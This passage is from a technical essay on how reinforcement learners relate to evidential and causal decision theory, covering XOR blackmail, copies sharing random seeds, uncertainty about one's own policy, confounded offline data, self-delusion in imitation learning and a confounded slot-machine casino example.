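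Kosoy also raised *XOR blackmail*, a case in which following the evidence costs money. A blackmailer knows whether the agent's house has termites and foresees whether the agent would pay. He sends a letter demanding money only if either the house has termites or the agent will pay on receiving the letter, but not both. EDT recommends paying because anyone who gets the letter and pays has no termites, while CDT recommends refusing because paying doesn't remove termites.

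Suppose termites cost 100 and occur in 20% of rounds, and the blackmailer asks for 10. A learner that keeps an average for each response to a letter finds that paying is followed by a loss of 10 and refusing by a loss of 100, so it learns to pay. If it always pays, it gets a letter in every round without termites and loses 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 10 = 28 per round, whereas it would lose only 20 if it always refused. As Finnveden wrote in the thread, the agent that takes one box gets more money but also gives in to blackmail, and is blackmailed for that reason. The learner's averages cover only the rounds in which a letter came, so they don't measure how many more letters it gets because it is willing to pay.

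Kosoy proposed a different kind of learner, closely related to the infra-Bayesian agents of the previous section. It considers hypotheses that predict only part of what will happen and relies on the one that guarantees the best result. One hypothesis is that termites occur in 20% of rounds whatever the agent does, in which case refusing to pay guarantees an average loss of at most 20. Another is that paying after a letter prevents termites. This fits everything the agent has seen, but it doesn't predict whether a letter will come, so it guarantees only that the loss won't exceed 100. The agent therefore relies on the first hypothesis and refuses to pay.

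### An early experiment

Meyer and colleagues had already tried both kinds of correlation in 2016, though not with this question in mind. They imagined two undersea robots that can't communicate and must each decide whether to repair an oil leak. Each robot loses 2,000 if both repair it and 3,000 if neither does. If only one repairs it, that robot loses 4,000 and the other loses 1,000. Subtracting each loss from 3,000 and dividing by 1,000 gives the payoffs of the twin prisoner's dilemma used here.

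In the Newcomb version, a prediction matched the learner's own choice with a fixed probability. Meyer and colleagues tested SARSA and a learner that kept plain averages, both with ε-greedy exploration, for 10,000 steps and over 50 runs. Repairing has the higher conditional average if the match probability is above 0.75. SARSA learned to repair when the probability was well above that value and not to repair when it was well below. It chose more or less at random near 0.75. The learner with plain averages behaved similarly but came closer to an agent that calculated the expected utilities directly.

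In the prisoner's dilemma version, the same algorithms with the same individual payoffs learned not to repair. They learned to repair only when each received the sum of both robots' payoffs. The two versions make a fairly clean comparison because they differed in whether the other side's choice was correlated with the learner's draw.

The paper sometimes calls the match probability the chance that the other robot will repair, but its expected-utility formula makes sense only if the number is the chance that the two robots make the same choice. If the other robot repaired with a fixed probability regardless of what the first robot did, refusing to repair would be better by 1,000 whatever that probability was. The results are what the arithmetic predicts, and they confirm that standard algorithms follow the conditional average. They don't show that the correlation would arise in practice, because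 the experimenters wrote it into the simulation.

Meyer and colleagues say the result arises because reinforcement learning maximises expected cumulative reward. They suggest investigating techniques from CDT for situations where this kind of choice is undesirable.

### Where a program's draws could be correlated with its surroundings

A pseudo-random generator can effectively satisfy the independence premise even though it is deterministic. Its draws are effectively independent of the environment if nothing in the environment has the seed or runs the same generator.

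Someone who has the seed as well as the program's code and observations can run it once and see what it will do, instead of estimating its probabilities from many runs. In the thread under Finnveden's post, Kosoy said that perfect prediction requires either a deterministic agent or a predictor with access to the agent's random bits. She considered the version in which the predictor responds to probabilities harder for a learner, because the learner would struggle to discover that behaviour from experience.

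Programmers often fix seeds so that they can reproduce a result, which makes it easy to create copies with the same seed by accident. But if one copy makes a single extra draw, the two sequences of random numbers no longer line up. The way each program turns a number into an action also matters. Suppose the learner cooperates when the number is below 0.5, while a copy with its actions listed in the opposite order defects. They have the same policy and the same seed, but they always do opposite things. Cooperating then earns −1 and defecting earns 2, so here the shared seed makes the learner even more inclined to defect.

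Training normally avoids strong correlation of this kind. A developer who compares many sampled answers to one question needs the answers to differ, and so gives each its own random numbers. If two copies play against each other and draw their moves one after the other from a single generator, their moves are also practically independent. In both cases, s is close to zero.

Deployment may be different from training. A language model usually writes by drawing each *token*, a word or part of a word, from a probability distribution. With *deterministic decoding*, it always takes the most probable token. Two copies with the same prompt then give the same answer, apart from small numerical differences between machines, which amounts to s = 1. But a model that always gives the same answer can't learn by comparing answers, so it has to learn beforehand, while it still samples. If its developers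 trained it on twin dilemmas with independent draws, it would have learned to defect, and switching off the randomness later wouldn't undo that. Two such copies would both defect and get 0, although EDT recommends cooperating in that situation.

Something similar can happen within training if a program's usual choices are predictable but its exploration isn't. Suppose an ε-greedy learner usually one-boxes, and a perfect predictor of its usual choice fills the box accordingly. If the learner explores using noise from a physical device that the predictor can't read, two-boxing earns 15 on the rare occasions it is drawn, while the usual choice earns 10. The predictor may be right in 99% of episodes, but the learner's estimate for two-boxing comes entirely from the episodes in which the predictor is wrong. Even a little independent exploration therefore means that, for the learner's comparison,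 the predictor is again predicting the policy rather than the action.

Human randomness raises the same issue. A coin flip may be unpredictable in practice, but Neal notes that a predictor which simulated a participant in full detail would have to simulate her surroundings too, perhaps including the coin. He also describes randomising mentally, where the participant takes one box if the digits of her phone number have an even sum. Few people know whether their sum is even before they work it out, so the result is random from the participant's point of view. But the phone number acts as a seed, so a sufficiently detailed simulation of her thoughts could still predict the result.

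Neal argues that nearly perfect prediction of people is possible only through such simulation, and that CDT then recommends one-boxing. If a simulated participant has the same experiences as a real one, a participant can't know whether she is real or simulated. If she is the simulation, her choice causes the real box to be full or empty. With boxes of 10 and 5 and an even chance of being either, one-boxing causes an expected gain of 5 for the real participant, while also taking the second box causes an expected gain of 2.5. When the simulations are unreliable and the predictor runs several, Neal finds that a participant may do best by choosing at random. All of this assumes that a simulation is conscious and cares how much money the real participant gets.

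A program whose predictor runs a second copy with the same seed is in a comparable position, so a CDT agent that reasoned as Neal does would also one-box. The learner one-boxes without this reasoning, because its average reward for one-boxing is higher. So its one-boxing can't show that it follows EDT rather than CDT with this kind of uncertainty about where it is.

Copies raise a further problem for CDT, because standard causal graphs can't represent some cases involving them. An agent may know the code and seed it shares with its copy without having worked out which action they produce. It could then infer the copy's action from its own, even though it already knows every physical cause the two have in common. Oesterheld's 2019 paper sets such cases aside for this reason, but mentions two possible repairs. One adds a node for the output of the abstract algorithm, as a common cause of both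 actions. The other adds non-causal links to the graph, which would require a new formal statement of CDT. Oesterheld also notes that changing the concept of causation may change what CDT recommends. For instance, if an agent counts the algorithm's output as something its choice causes, CDT recommends cooperating with a copy that shares its seed.

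## When the agent is uncertain about its own policy

Suppose two copies of a program draw their actions from the same policy, each using independent random numbers. Someone who knows the policy learns nothing about one action from seeing the other, but someone who doesn't know it learns a little about the policy from either action, and so about the other action too. Calling the actions "a priori uncorrelated" is therefore ambiguous unless we specify whether the policy is known beforehand.

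The independence premise holds the policy fixed, so it describes an agent that knows its own policy. An EDT agent playing against its copy may not know its policy. It can then have good evidential reasons to cooperate in a game where reinforcement learning teaches it to defect, even though the two copies share no random seed and no predictor foresees their random draws.

### The same draws with and without knowledge of the policy

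Suppose an agent in the twin prisoner's dilemma thinks its policy cooperates with probability either 0.9 or 0.1, and considers the two equally likely. Its copy has the same policy. Before acting, the agent estimates a 0.5 chance that its copy will cooperate. If it finds itself cooperating, it becomes 90% confident that the policy is the cooperative one, and its estimate rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If it finds itself defecting, its estimate falls to 0.18.

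| What the agent knows | Cooperating earns | Defecting earns |
|---|---|---|
| The policy cooperates with probability 0.9 | 0.80 | 1.80 |
| The policy cooperates with probability 0.1 | −0.80 | 0.20 |
| It could be either | 0.64 | 0.36 |

Defecting is better by 1 under each policy, but it looks worse by 0.28 to an agent that doesn't know which policy it has. This is because cooperative draws come mostly from the cooperative policy, whose copies also tend to cooperate. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. The unknown policy is a common cause of the agent's action and its outcome, like the lesion in the smoking case.

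Let θ be the policy's probability of cooperating, and count cooperation as 1 and defection as 0. The covariance of the two draws is the average of their covariance for each value of θ, plus the covariance that comes from variation in θ. The first part is zero because the draws are independent once θ is fixed, so the covariance equals the second part, which is the variance of θ under the agent's beliefs.

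### How much uncertainty EDT needs

Let m be the mean of the agent's prior over θ and v its variance. By Bayes' rule, the copy's chance of cooperating is

- E[θ²] / E[θ] = m + v/m if the agent cooperates, and
- E[θ(1 − θ)] / E[1 − θ] = m − v/(1 − m) if it defects.

The gap between these is v / (m(1 − m)). The denominator is the variance of the agent's own action, so the gap is the share of that variance that comes from the agent's uncertainty about its policy. The rest comes from the random draw.

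With payoffs of 2, 1, 0 and −1, cooperating costs the agent 1 and its copy's cooperation is worth 2. EDT therefore recommends cooperating if twice the gap is more than 1, which means

v > m(1 − m) / 2.

The variance of the prior must exceed half the variance of the action. If m is 0.5, the action has a variance of 0.25 and the threshold is 0.125. The table applies the rule to four priors with this mean. Beta(0.5, 0.5) is U-shaped, with more weight near 0 and 1.

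| Prior over θ | Variance | Copy's chance of cooperating if the agent cooperates / defects | Cooperating / defecting earns | EDT recommends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0 / 1 | Defecting |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 0.083 | 0.67 / 0.33 | 0.33 / 0.67 | Defecting |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 0.125 | 0.75 / 0.25 | 0.50 / 0.50 | Either |
| Certainly 0 or 1 | 0.25 | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | Cooperating |

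The usual claim that EDT cooperates with a copy assumes something like the bottom row. An agent that considers every value of θ equally likely should defect, even though it is very uncertain about its policy.

Evidence about its own past behaviour also moves an agent towards defecting. For a Beta(a, b) prior, the share of the action's variance that comes from not knowing the policy is 1/(a + b + 1), and each earlier draw the agent remembers adds 1 to a + b. EDT recommends defecting when this share is below one half, which is when a + b exceeds 1. Remembering one draw from the same policy is therefore enough, whichever Beta prior the agent started with.

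That result depends on the payoffs. Call the four payoffs T for defecting against a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for cooperating against a defector. If the agent's action were no evidence about its copy's, defecting would be better by

g = m(T − R) + (1 − m)(P − S)

on average. EDT recommends cooperating if the share is above g / (g + R − P). With the payoffs used here, g and R − P are both 1, which gives the threshold of one half.

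Suppose Newcomb's problem has prizes of $1,000 and $1,000,000, and the predictor fills the box with a probability equal to the agent's probability of one-boxing. The threshold is then 0.001. A uniform prior has a share of one third, which is above the threshold, so EDT one-boxes. Starting from that prior, the agent would have to remember about 1,000 of its own draws before EDT switched to two-boxing. If the mean is 0.5, EDT switches once the standard deviation of the agent's prior falls below about 1.6 percentage points. An agent that follows EDT could therefore one-box in Newcomb's problem and defect against its copy, with the same beliefs about itself in both cases.

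### Why the learning rule does not share the uncertainty

The REINFORCE update doesn't depend on the agent's prior over θ, so it is the same whether a program knows its probability, is unsure of it or has no beliefs at all. The only rewards that count are those earned under the agent's actual policy, and under any policy defecting earns 1 more than cooperating. An EDT agent in the bottom row of the first table would be right by EDT's standard to cooperate, but training would still make it less likely to do so.

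An agent can have a policy without knowing what it is. The weights of a neural network determine how often it cooperates in a given situation, but the network may have no way to work out this frequency before it answers. Even its designers might have to sample many answers to estimate it. The frequency affects the rewards whether or not anyone has measured it.

A learner's averages can resemble the beliefs of an agent that is uncertain about its own policy if they combine rewards from periods when the learner followed different policies. The ε-greedy learner that one-boxed nearly all the time was an example. REINFORCE avoids this by using each reward only to update the policy that produced it.

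### Conditioning on a policy

Everitt and colleagues define two versions of EDT, which differ in what the agent treats as evidence. The *action-evidential* agent updates its beliefs on the action it is about to take. The *policy-evidential* agent updates on its whole future policy, including what it would do in situations that may never arise.

They compare action-evidential and policy-evidential agents in a longer version of the kitten problem. The agent can pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it. If it skips the doctor, it might later meet a kitten. Both agents plan not to stroke the kitten, because stroking it would be evidence of infection. The policy-evidential agent counts this plan as evidence from the start, concludes that it is probably healthy and doesn't see the doctor. The action-evidential agent doesn't count the plan as evidence until it meets a kitten, so it pays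 for the test.

For example, suppose that half the population is infected, that infected people stroke a kitten they meet with probability 0.8 and healthy people with probability 0.2, and that an agent that skips the doctor has a 50% chance of meeting a kitten. The probability that such an agent's behaviour is consistent with the plan not to stroke a kitten is 60% if it is infected and 90% if it is healthy. Conditioning on the plan therefore lowers the probability of infection from 50% to 40%, before the agent has done anything with a kitten.

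CDT has only one version, because intervening on the whole future policy gives the same prediction for the next observation as intervening on the next action alone. Everitt and colleagues prove this equivalence, which holds because interventions provide no evidence about the hidden state. In their example, the causal agent sees the doctor and then strokes the kitten.

The two evidential agents agree in another example, where the agent may look inside the opaque box before choosing in Newcomb's problem. Both refuse to look because they would take both boxes once they knew what was in the opaque one, so planning to look would be evidence that it is empty. The causal agent intends to take both boxes anyway and doesn't care whether it looks.

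Everitt and colleagues consider only deterministic policies. In a one-shot game, such a policy is just an action, so their two versions of EDT agree. With randomised policies, the two versions can differ even in a single round of the twin prisoner's dilemma. An agent that conditions on having a policy that cooperates with probability p expects to earn p, so its expected earnings are highest if it conditions on always cooperating. This holds even for the uniform prior, with which an agent that conditions on its action should defect.

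Conditioning on the policy in this way ranks policies in the same order as direct policy search does when the copy always shares the trial policy. It can't rank alternatives for an agent that is certain of its policy, because that agent gives every other policy a probability of zero.

### Agents that predict their own actions

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) builds a theory of learning around this kind of uncertainty. Its agents assign weights to *universes*, which are probability distributions over the whole sequence of an agent's actions and observations. Each universe therefore includes a hypothesis about the agent's policy as well as one about its surroundings. To predict what would follow an action, the agent first raises the weights of the universes in which that action was likely, then takes the weighted average of their predictions.

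In Meulemans and colleagues' model of a repeated game, the players in each universe act independently, given the earlier moves. An agent's action can still be evidence about the other player's simultaneous move, because it is evidence about which universe they are in. The example with policies of 0.9 and 0.1 has two universes, one in which both players have the cooperative policy and one in which neither does. If the agent thought the other player's policy was unrelated to its own, it would consider four universes equally likely, and its action would not be evidence about the other player. Meulemans and colleagues prove more generally that when an agent's prior treats its policy and its environment as unrelated, it behaves like an ordinary Bayesian agent that does not include itself in its model of the world.

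They argue that good priors should link the two, because several AI systems may come from the same base model, organisms share genes, and separate agents often arrive at similar solutions to similar problems. They also appeal to Occam's razor, since the description of a universe containing two identical agents is roughly half as long as that of one containing two different agents of similar complexity.

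The main example is a prisoner's dilemma that two identical agents play repeatedly. The agents care only about the current round, but they remember earlier ones. Each starts with a probability α that the other player is an exact copy. Otherwise, it assumes that the other player's policy is an independent draw from the same pool of deterministic policies. With the payoffs in this example, the agent should cooperate once it is more than 50% confident that it faces a copy.

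Two copies that break ties in the same way always make the same move, and each match is evidence that they are copies. Let α be the agent's prior probability that it faces a copy, and m_k the probability that a random policy from the pool would defect for the first k rounds. After k rounds of mutual defection, the agent's confidence that it faces a copy is above 50% if α is above m_k / (1 + m_k). Suppose α is 0.2 and m_k is 0.55 after one round, 0.325 after two and 0.2125 after three. The agent's confidence is then about 43% after two rounds and 54% after three, so both agents defect three times and cooperate from the fourth round on. If α is too small, they defect forever. When 10% of the pool defects forever against a defector, this happens for any α up to about 9%.

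This example resembles the bottom row of the table of priors, because every policy in the pool is deterministic. An observer who knew the policy would still see the agents' moves match, whereas independent draws from a randomised policy could differ.

### What the convergence result requires

Meulemans and colleagues use two new kinds of equilibrium to describe where such agents end up. In a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, each agent does what is best according to its own beliefs, including those about what its actions indicate, and nothing that happens contradicts those beliefs. In an *embedded equilibrium*, the agents instead share one way of working out what a departure from their policies would indicate. A designer's decision to run the same program twice could justify such a shared view. Mutual cooperation in the twin prisoner's dilemma can be an equilibrium of either kind, though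 it is never a Nash equilibrium.

Once both copies always cooperate, defecting has probability zero, so conditioning on it is undefined. Meulemans and colleagues use a limit to define what the agent believes its copy would do if the agent defected. They start with an agent that gives a small probability ε to both copies defecting and the rest to both cooperating, then let ε shrink to zero. For every positive ε, defecting indicates that the copy defects too, so the agent prefers to cooperate.

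Another way of taking the limit favours defection. Suppose each copy defects with probability ε, using its own random numbers. However small ε is, an agent that knows this and finds itself defecting should expect its copy to cooperate, so defecting is worth about 2 and cooperating about 1. In both limits the copies always cooperate, so observing mutual cooperation cannot show which limit is right about defection. The second limit is accurate for a program that draws its actions independently of its copy. Cooperation in this equilibrium therefore depends on what each agent believes its copy would do if the agent defected, which never happens.

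The convergence theorem covers games that repeat forever, with agents who see all the moves and know their own payoffs. For any small tolerance, there is a time after which the agents are very likely to be in a subjective embedded equilibrium, with prediction errors no larger than that tolerance. If they all have the same beliefs about universes, their play also comes close to that of an approximate embedded equilibrium. The theorem doesn't guarantee cooperation, since defecting forever is also an equilibrium.

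It has two conditions. The *grain of uncertainty* requires the agent to assign nonzero probability to every action in every history. The *grain of truth* roughly requires the agent to give some weight to the actual universe, which includes the agent itself. This second condition is hard to satisfy because the agent's policy depends on its beliefs. Adding the policy to its hypotheses changes those beliefs, which may in turn change the policy. Meulemans and colleagues avoid this circularity with an idealised predictor that can make predictions about programs that use the same predictor, and they prove that such a predictor exists.

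Even with a grain of truth, convergence may constrain behaviour very little outside these simple games. If agents must also learn what their rewards are, any set of deterministic policies is part of some subjective embedded equilibrium. An agent may believe that departing from its policy would be catastrophic, and since it never departs, it never finds out otherwise. Meulemans and colleagues suggest more active exploration as a remedy.

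In the twin prisoner's dilemma, however, exploration could also destroy cooperation. If the copies explored with independent random numbers and their hypotheses allowed for this, each would learn that the other usually cooperates on the rare occasions when it defects. It would then predict a higher reward for defecting than for cooperating, for the same reason that a Q-learner's average reward is higher for defecting.

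In this more general setting, an ordinary Bayesian agent can also learn to cooperate with its copy if it starts with enough confidence that its environment reproduces its moves. It then falsely believes that its cooperation causes the other player to cooperate, while the agent with beliefs about universes treats its own cooperation only as evidence that the other player cooperates. Kosoy and Finnveden described a learner that one-boxes in much the same two ways.

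The results don't carry over directly to trained systems. Meulemans and colleagues chose EDT partly because current foundation models estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily allow for causal interventions. But they also point out that developers usually start a policy from a pretrained predictive model and then train it with model-free reinforcement learning. That stage doesn't use the model's predictions to choose actions, and its updates compare rewards under the current policy. The theorems don't establish that a trained network updates its beliefs about itself by Bayes' rule, assigns positive probability to the true universe or plans using those beliefs.

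A version of the agent that looks only a fixed number of steps ahead is closer to practical planning systems. Its convergence proof needs an extra assumption, which Meulemans and colleagues report does not hold for the Occam-style priors in their general theory. They can drop the assumption if the agent looks further and further ahead over time.

### Probabilities for one's own options

All of this assumes that an agent can assign probabilities to its own actions. Some philosophers deny that it can do so while it is still deciding. They argue that an agent that is deliberating must treat its options as open, whereas assigning a probability of 0.9 to cooperating means predicting that it will cooperate.

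We usually measure someone's probability for an event by the odds at which they would bet on it. But an agent offered a bet on its own cooperation can win by cooperating, so its willingness to bet reveals what it plans to do rather than how likely it thinks cooperation is. If such an agent has no probabilities for its actions, we cannot apply the variance rule to it.

One reply is that EDT uses probabilities given each action, and an agent may have these without having a probability for the action itself. For example, an agent that knows it faces a deterministic copy knows that their moves will match, so it can conclude that cooperating earns 1 and defecting earns 0 before it has any view about which it will do. The reply works less well for the other rows of the table, where the agent gets its conditional probabilities by considering how likely its action would be under each possible policy.

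The planning agents of Meulemans and colleagues separate prediction from choice only in part. When such an agent compares its options, it ignores its forecast of what it will do and considers only what would follow each action. But it still needs to know how likely each universe made an action in order to treat that action as evidence about which universe it is in. Everitt and colleagues likewise require their agent's model to give every action a nonzero probability, because the agent couldn't condition on an action it had ruled out. They accept that this makes the model wrong about the agent's real policy, which is deterministic.

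The objection is weaker for a reinforcement learner's sampled action. The policy gives the action a probability and a random number determines whether it is taken, so a probability of 0.9 describes the draw much as one sixth describes a roll of a die. A program with a fixed policy can't win a bet on its own cooperation by deciding to cooperate.

A language model that reasons before it answers is a harder case, because it samples its reasoning as well as its answer. Seen from outside, the model has some probability of cooperating when it reads the question, but by the end of its reasoning that probability may be close to 0 or 1. Offering the model a bet also changes the question, and may change the probability.

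## Hidden common causes, other agents' data and overseers' estimates

The argument for CDT assumes that the learner gathers its own data, that nothing hidden influences its actions, and that its reward measures what actually happened. Reinforcement learners usually meet these conditions, but when a condition fails, the same learning rule can favour different actions.

### Learning from another driver's record

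An *offline* learner trains on a fixed record of someone else's actions, without acting itself. In an example that Schulte and Poupart adapt from earlier work, a program learns to drive from drone footage. The footage shows where the other cars were but not whether their tail lights were on. The drivers could see the tail lights of the car in front, which influenced when they braked.

Suppose the record covers 1,000 moments when one car was close behind another. The light in front was on in 200 of them, and the driver behind braked in 190 of these. The light was off in the other 800, and the driver braked in 40. When the light was on, 10% of the drivers who braked had a near miss, compared with 50% of those who didn't. When it was off, nobody had a near miss.

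| | Times in the record | Near misses | Rate in the record | Rate if the choice ignores the light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking | 230 | 19 | 8.3% | 2% |
| Not braking | 770 | 5 | 0.6% | 10% |

A program that averaged the outcomes that followed each action would learn not to brake. More footage wouldn't help, because the rates would stay the same. The tail light is a confounder, like the lesion in the smoking case, and the program's averages are conditional rather than causal.

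The program's limited view would not cause this mistake by itself. If the program drove a car itself and braked at random, with only the drone's view, it still couldn't see the tail lights. But the lights couldn't influence its braking either, so it would measure rates of 2% and 10%.

Learning from others is therefore safe if the learner can see whatever they based their decisions on. The Go program AlphaGo started its training on recorded games by masters, and Schulte and Poupart point out that nothing on a Go board is hidden. In the published version of their paper, *When Should Reinforcement Learning Use Causal Reasoning?* (2025), their condition is that the learner could carry out the demonstrator's policy itself. A program that can't see tail lights can't follow the rule "brake when the light comes on", so a record of drivers who follow it may be misleading.

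An online learner that stores its own experience and learns from it later also meets this condition, though the data may be out of date if a predictor has responded to a change of policy.

Confounding can also distort the estimated value of a whole policy. Schulte and Poupart's hockey coach might ask how often an attack would end in a goal if a player near the goal shot half the time. The coach doesn't know the player's health. A shot ends the attack, and holding back keeps the puck with probability 1/2. Using the recorded success rate of 1/2 for close shots, the coach would estimate 1/3. The correct success rate for a player of unknown health is 1/4, as before, so the correct estimate is 1/6.

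### An imitator that treats its guesses as evidence

Some programs imitate an expert by predicting the expert's next action and then taking it. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows how this can go wrong. In its example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, and each arrangement is equally likely. The expert knows which box contains the prize and always opens it. A model trained on the expert's record learns that each box is opened half the time and that opening a box always reveals the prize.

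Now the program has to choose a box without information about where the prize is. It follows its model and picks one at random. If it then treats its own choice as it would the expert's, it assigns probability 1 to the prize being in the box it picked, although the real probability is 1/2. Ortega and colleagues call this a *self-delusion*.

Let θ be the location of the prize, a the action and o what follows. When the expert acts, an observer should update by the rule

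P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a).

The middle factor is the probability that an expert who knew the location would open that box. It doesn't belong in the update if the program chose without that knowledge. Treating the action as an intervention removes it:

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a).

The program still learns from what it finds in the box, but not from the fact that it opened the box. Ortega and colleagues note that standard reinforcement learning already uses this second rule. Standard reinforcement learning treats an action as a label that selects one distribution over outcomes, rather than as a random event with its own causes.

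The report also includes a demonstration using a slot machine with several arms. Two programs imitated an imperfect expert who knew which arm was best. One program counted its own past choices as evidence and the other didn't. Each played three runs of 20 rounds. In one run, the first program played the wrong arm 19 times and won only five times. Each time it played that arm, it raised its estimate of the probability that an expert would have chosen it. It settled on the best arm in only one of its three runs, while the second program explored more and was mostly playing the best arm by the end of all three. These six short runs illustrate the mechanism but provide little evidence of how often it causes trouble.

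*Shaking the foundations* extends the diagnosis to language models, which learn from text by people who often had information the model lacks. When a model continues its own text, it may treat a confident sentence it has just produced as evidence that the writer knew the facts. The paper illustrates this with an invented conversation in which a fast-food assistant keeps announcing cheeseburgers after a customer has corrected it twice. It does not measure how many real errors arise this way, and it acknowledges that the effect is small when the rest of the text reveals most of what the writer knew.

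### Whether the repair requires CDT

The repair uses the do-operator, but someone who prefers EDT can accept it. On their account, the program learned from data in which the action always matched the prize's location, and it then acted in a setting where the two were independent. Its predictions failed because the distribution had changed. The recorded distribution is

P(θ, o | a) = P(θ | a) × P(o | θ, a),

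and the one that applies when the program acts is

P′(θ, o | a) = P(θ) × P(o | θ, a).

Intervening on the action in the original model gives P′. So an agent that maximises conditional expected utility under P′ makes the same choices as one that maximises causal expected utility under the original distribution. The causal graph is a convenient way to describe the change, but an EDT agent only needs to know that the change has happened.

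The two accounts give different answers when the correlation continues after the program takes over. Suppose the machine that places the prize uses the same random seed as the program, so that the program's choice matches the location 90% of the time. Conditioning predicts a 90% chance of the prize, which is how often the program would win it. The do-operator still gives 50%, the chance of winning if something other than the program's own generator had made the choice. In the twin prisoner's dilemma with a shared seed, EDT and CDT recommend different actions because of this same difference. The prize-or-frog example contains no lasting correlation, so it provides no reason to prefer CDT.

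Both accounts need information that isn't in the expert's record. Ortega and colleagues point out that if opening a box *determined* where the prize was, the record could look the same, but the program would be right to expect success every time. Someone therefore has to know whether the choice or the prize's location came first. An EDT agent similarly needs to know whether choice and location will still match when it chooses for itself. The record also doesn't show what happens when someone opens the wrong box, because the expert never does.

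Ortega and colleagues propose a training method called *counterfactual teaching*. The program predicts what the expert would do, then takes an action sampled from that prediction. The expert, who knows the hidden facts, reveals what she would have done, and the training penalises the program's prediction if it gave her action a low probability. The episode then continues from the program's action. After enough training, the program predicts the expert's actions correctly even when the history contains its own uninformed choices.

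One could describe this as training the program on the kind of history it will meet later, which fits the EDT account. Ortega and colleagues distinguish it from an older method, DAgger, which also asks an expert to label situations that the learner's own actions have led to. They describe DAgger as a remedy for distribution shift, whose advantage disappears if the learner can predict the expert perfectly. But the bias they describe remains however good the model is and however much data it has. The disagreement is partly about what "distribution shift" covers. A learner may meet situations that are rare in its data or, as in the prize-or-frog problem, familiar situations in which actions no longer carry the information they used to.

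Counterfactual teaching needs an expert who is available to answer. Ortega and colleagues consider the problem open when there are only recorded demonstrations. Once the program acts differently from the expert, the recording no longer shows what would happen next. The trainers can't switch to another recording that began with the program's action, because the hidden facts may have been different there. Even a record containing every possible sequence wouldn't solve this without some assumptions about the hidden facts.

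### The greedy casino

An agent can also act for reasons it doesn't know. In *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders*, Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl imagine a casino with two slot machines. The casino knows that customers' choices depend on whether they are drunk and whether a machine is blinking, but the customers don't realise this. The four combinations are equally common. The casino installs machines that detect the customer's condition and set the probability of a win accordingly.

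| Customer and lights | Machine the customer would choose | Machine 1 pays out | Machine 2 pays out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sober, not blinking | 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Sober, blinking | 2 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Drunk, not blinking | 2 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Drunk, blinking | 1 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

Customers who choose their own machine win 15% of the time, although the law requires at least 30%. Inspectors test the casino by recruiting customers and sending each one to a random machine. Both machines pay out 30% of the time in this test, so the casino passes.

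The inspectors' figures are correct causal effects, averaged over all customers. But they make the machines look equally good, so a learner that relies on them has no reason to prefer one machine to another. Bareinboim and colleagues tried several standard bandit algorithms, including ε-greedy, and none did better than choosing at random.

A customer's own inclination provides the missing information. Someone who feels drawn to machine 1 is either sober with no lights blinking or drunk with lights blinking, and these are equally likely. For such people, machine 1 pays out 15% of the time and machine 2 pays out 45%. The figures are reversed for people drawn to machine 2. A customer can therefore win 45% of the time by noticing which machine attracts her and playing the other one, even if she doesn't know the reason for the attraction.

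Someone could work out the 45% without trying this strategy. Half of all customers are drawn to machine 1 and half to machine 2. In the inspectors' test, machine 2 paid out at a rate of 0.30. On the casino floor, it pays 0.15 to the people drawn to it. If x is its payout rate for everyone else, then

0.30 = 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × x,

so x is 0.45. Neither the test nor the casino floor is enough alone, because each rates the two machines as equal.

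With more than two machines, this subtraction no longer determines the answer. Bareinboim and colleagues instead propose stopping the agent just before it acts, recording what it was about to do, and randomising its action separately for each inclination. The agent then chooses the action a with the highest E[Yₐ | X=x], where x is its inclination and Yₐ is the reward it would get from doing a.

They tested this idea with *Thompson sampling*, an algorithm that draws a plausible payout rate for each machine from its current beliefs and plays the machine with the highest draw. Over 1,000 plays, the ordinary version averaged about 150 fewer wins than a player who always chose the better machine. Taking account of the inclination reduced the gap to about 11, and also using the payouts observed on the casino floor as a head start reduced it to about 1, so nearly all of the improvement came from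 the inclination.

In a second experiment, machine 1 had the higher win rate on the casino floor (0.40 against 0.15), but machine 2 had the higher win rate in a randomised test (0.375 against 0.35). The best strategy was again to go against the inclination, which won 45% of the time. Over 1,000 plays, the ordinary algorithm fell about 84 wins short of that strategy, and the other two fell about 13 and 5 short.

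The casino example doesn't refute CDT, because E[Yₐ | X=x] is itself a causal quantity. It is the effect of playing a machine for someone with that inclination, and a CDT agent that knew its own inclination would use this quantity to choose. The example shows that a causal effect can be correct but averaged over too broad a group to guide a choice. In the earlier proof, the inclination belongs in o, the observations held fixed when comparing actions. Once it is included, an EDT agent makes the same choice as a CDT agent, much as the tickle defence would suggest.

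The advantage of going against one's inclination also depends on the casino not changing its machines. If many customers adopted the strategy, the casino could swap the payouts. The payouts would then depend on the customers' policy, and a table of averages for each inclination would be out of date.

### How far a program is transparent to itself

The gamblers seem to contradict Schulte and Poupart's claim that an agent is transparent to itself. Schulte and Poupart reply that people may be unaware of what causes their intentions, but that a program's interface defines its possible inputs and therefore the causes of its outputs. A learner with access to the program it is improving probably knows these causes.

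This reply works if the learner uses everything that the acting program used, but it may not. Suppose the delivery program chooses a road partly by whether its camera shows rain, but a separate part of the software records only the road and the length of the trip. The recorded averages then pool wet and dry mornings, which confounds them as before. The designers could find the cause by reading the code, but the learner would still compute misleading averages because it ignores the rain.

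However, the earlier proof doesn't need full transparency. A learner needn't know why it tends towards an action, as long as it records the tendency and then randomises its choice. In the casino, the gambler never finds out that drink and lights control her inclination. But if she records the inclination and then lets an independent coin choose the machine, her choice has no further connection with her condition, so her averages for each inclination are accurate.

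If it randomises without recording the tendency, its averages are still causal, but they equal the inspectors' 0.30. So hidden causes make a learner's averages evidential only if those causes affect the action it finally takes. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* treats policies that take account of an agent's first intention as a separate branch of the subject, meant for agents that have biases and operate in adversarial environments.

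### Overseers who score actions

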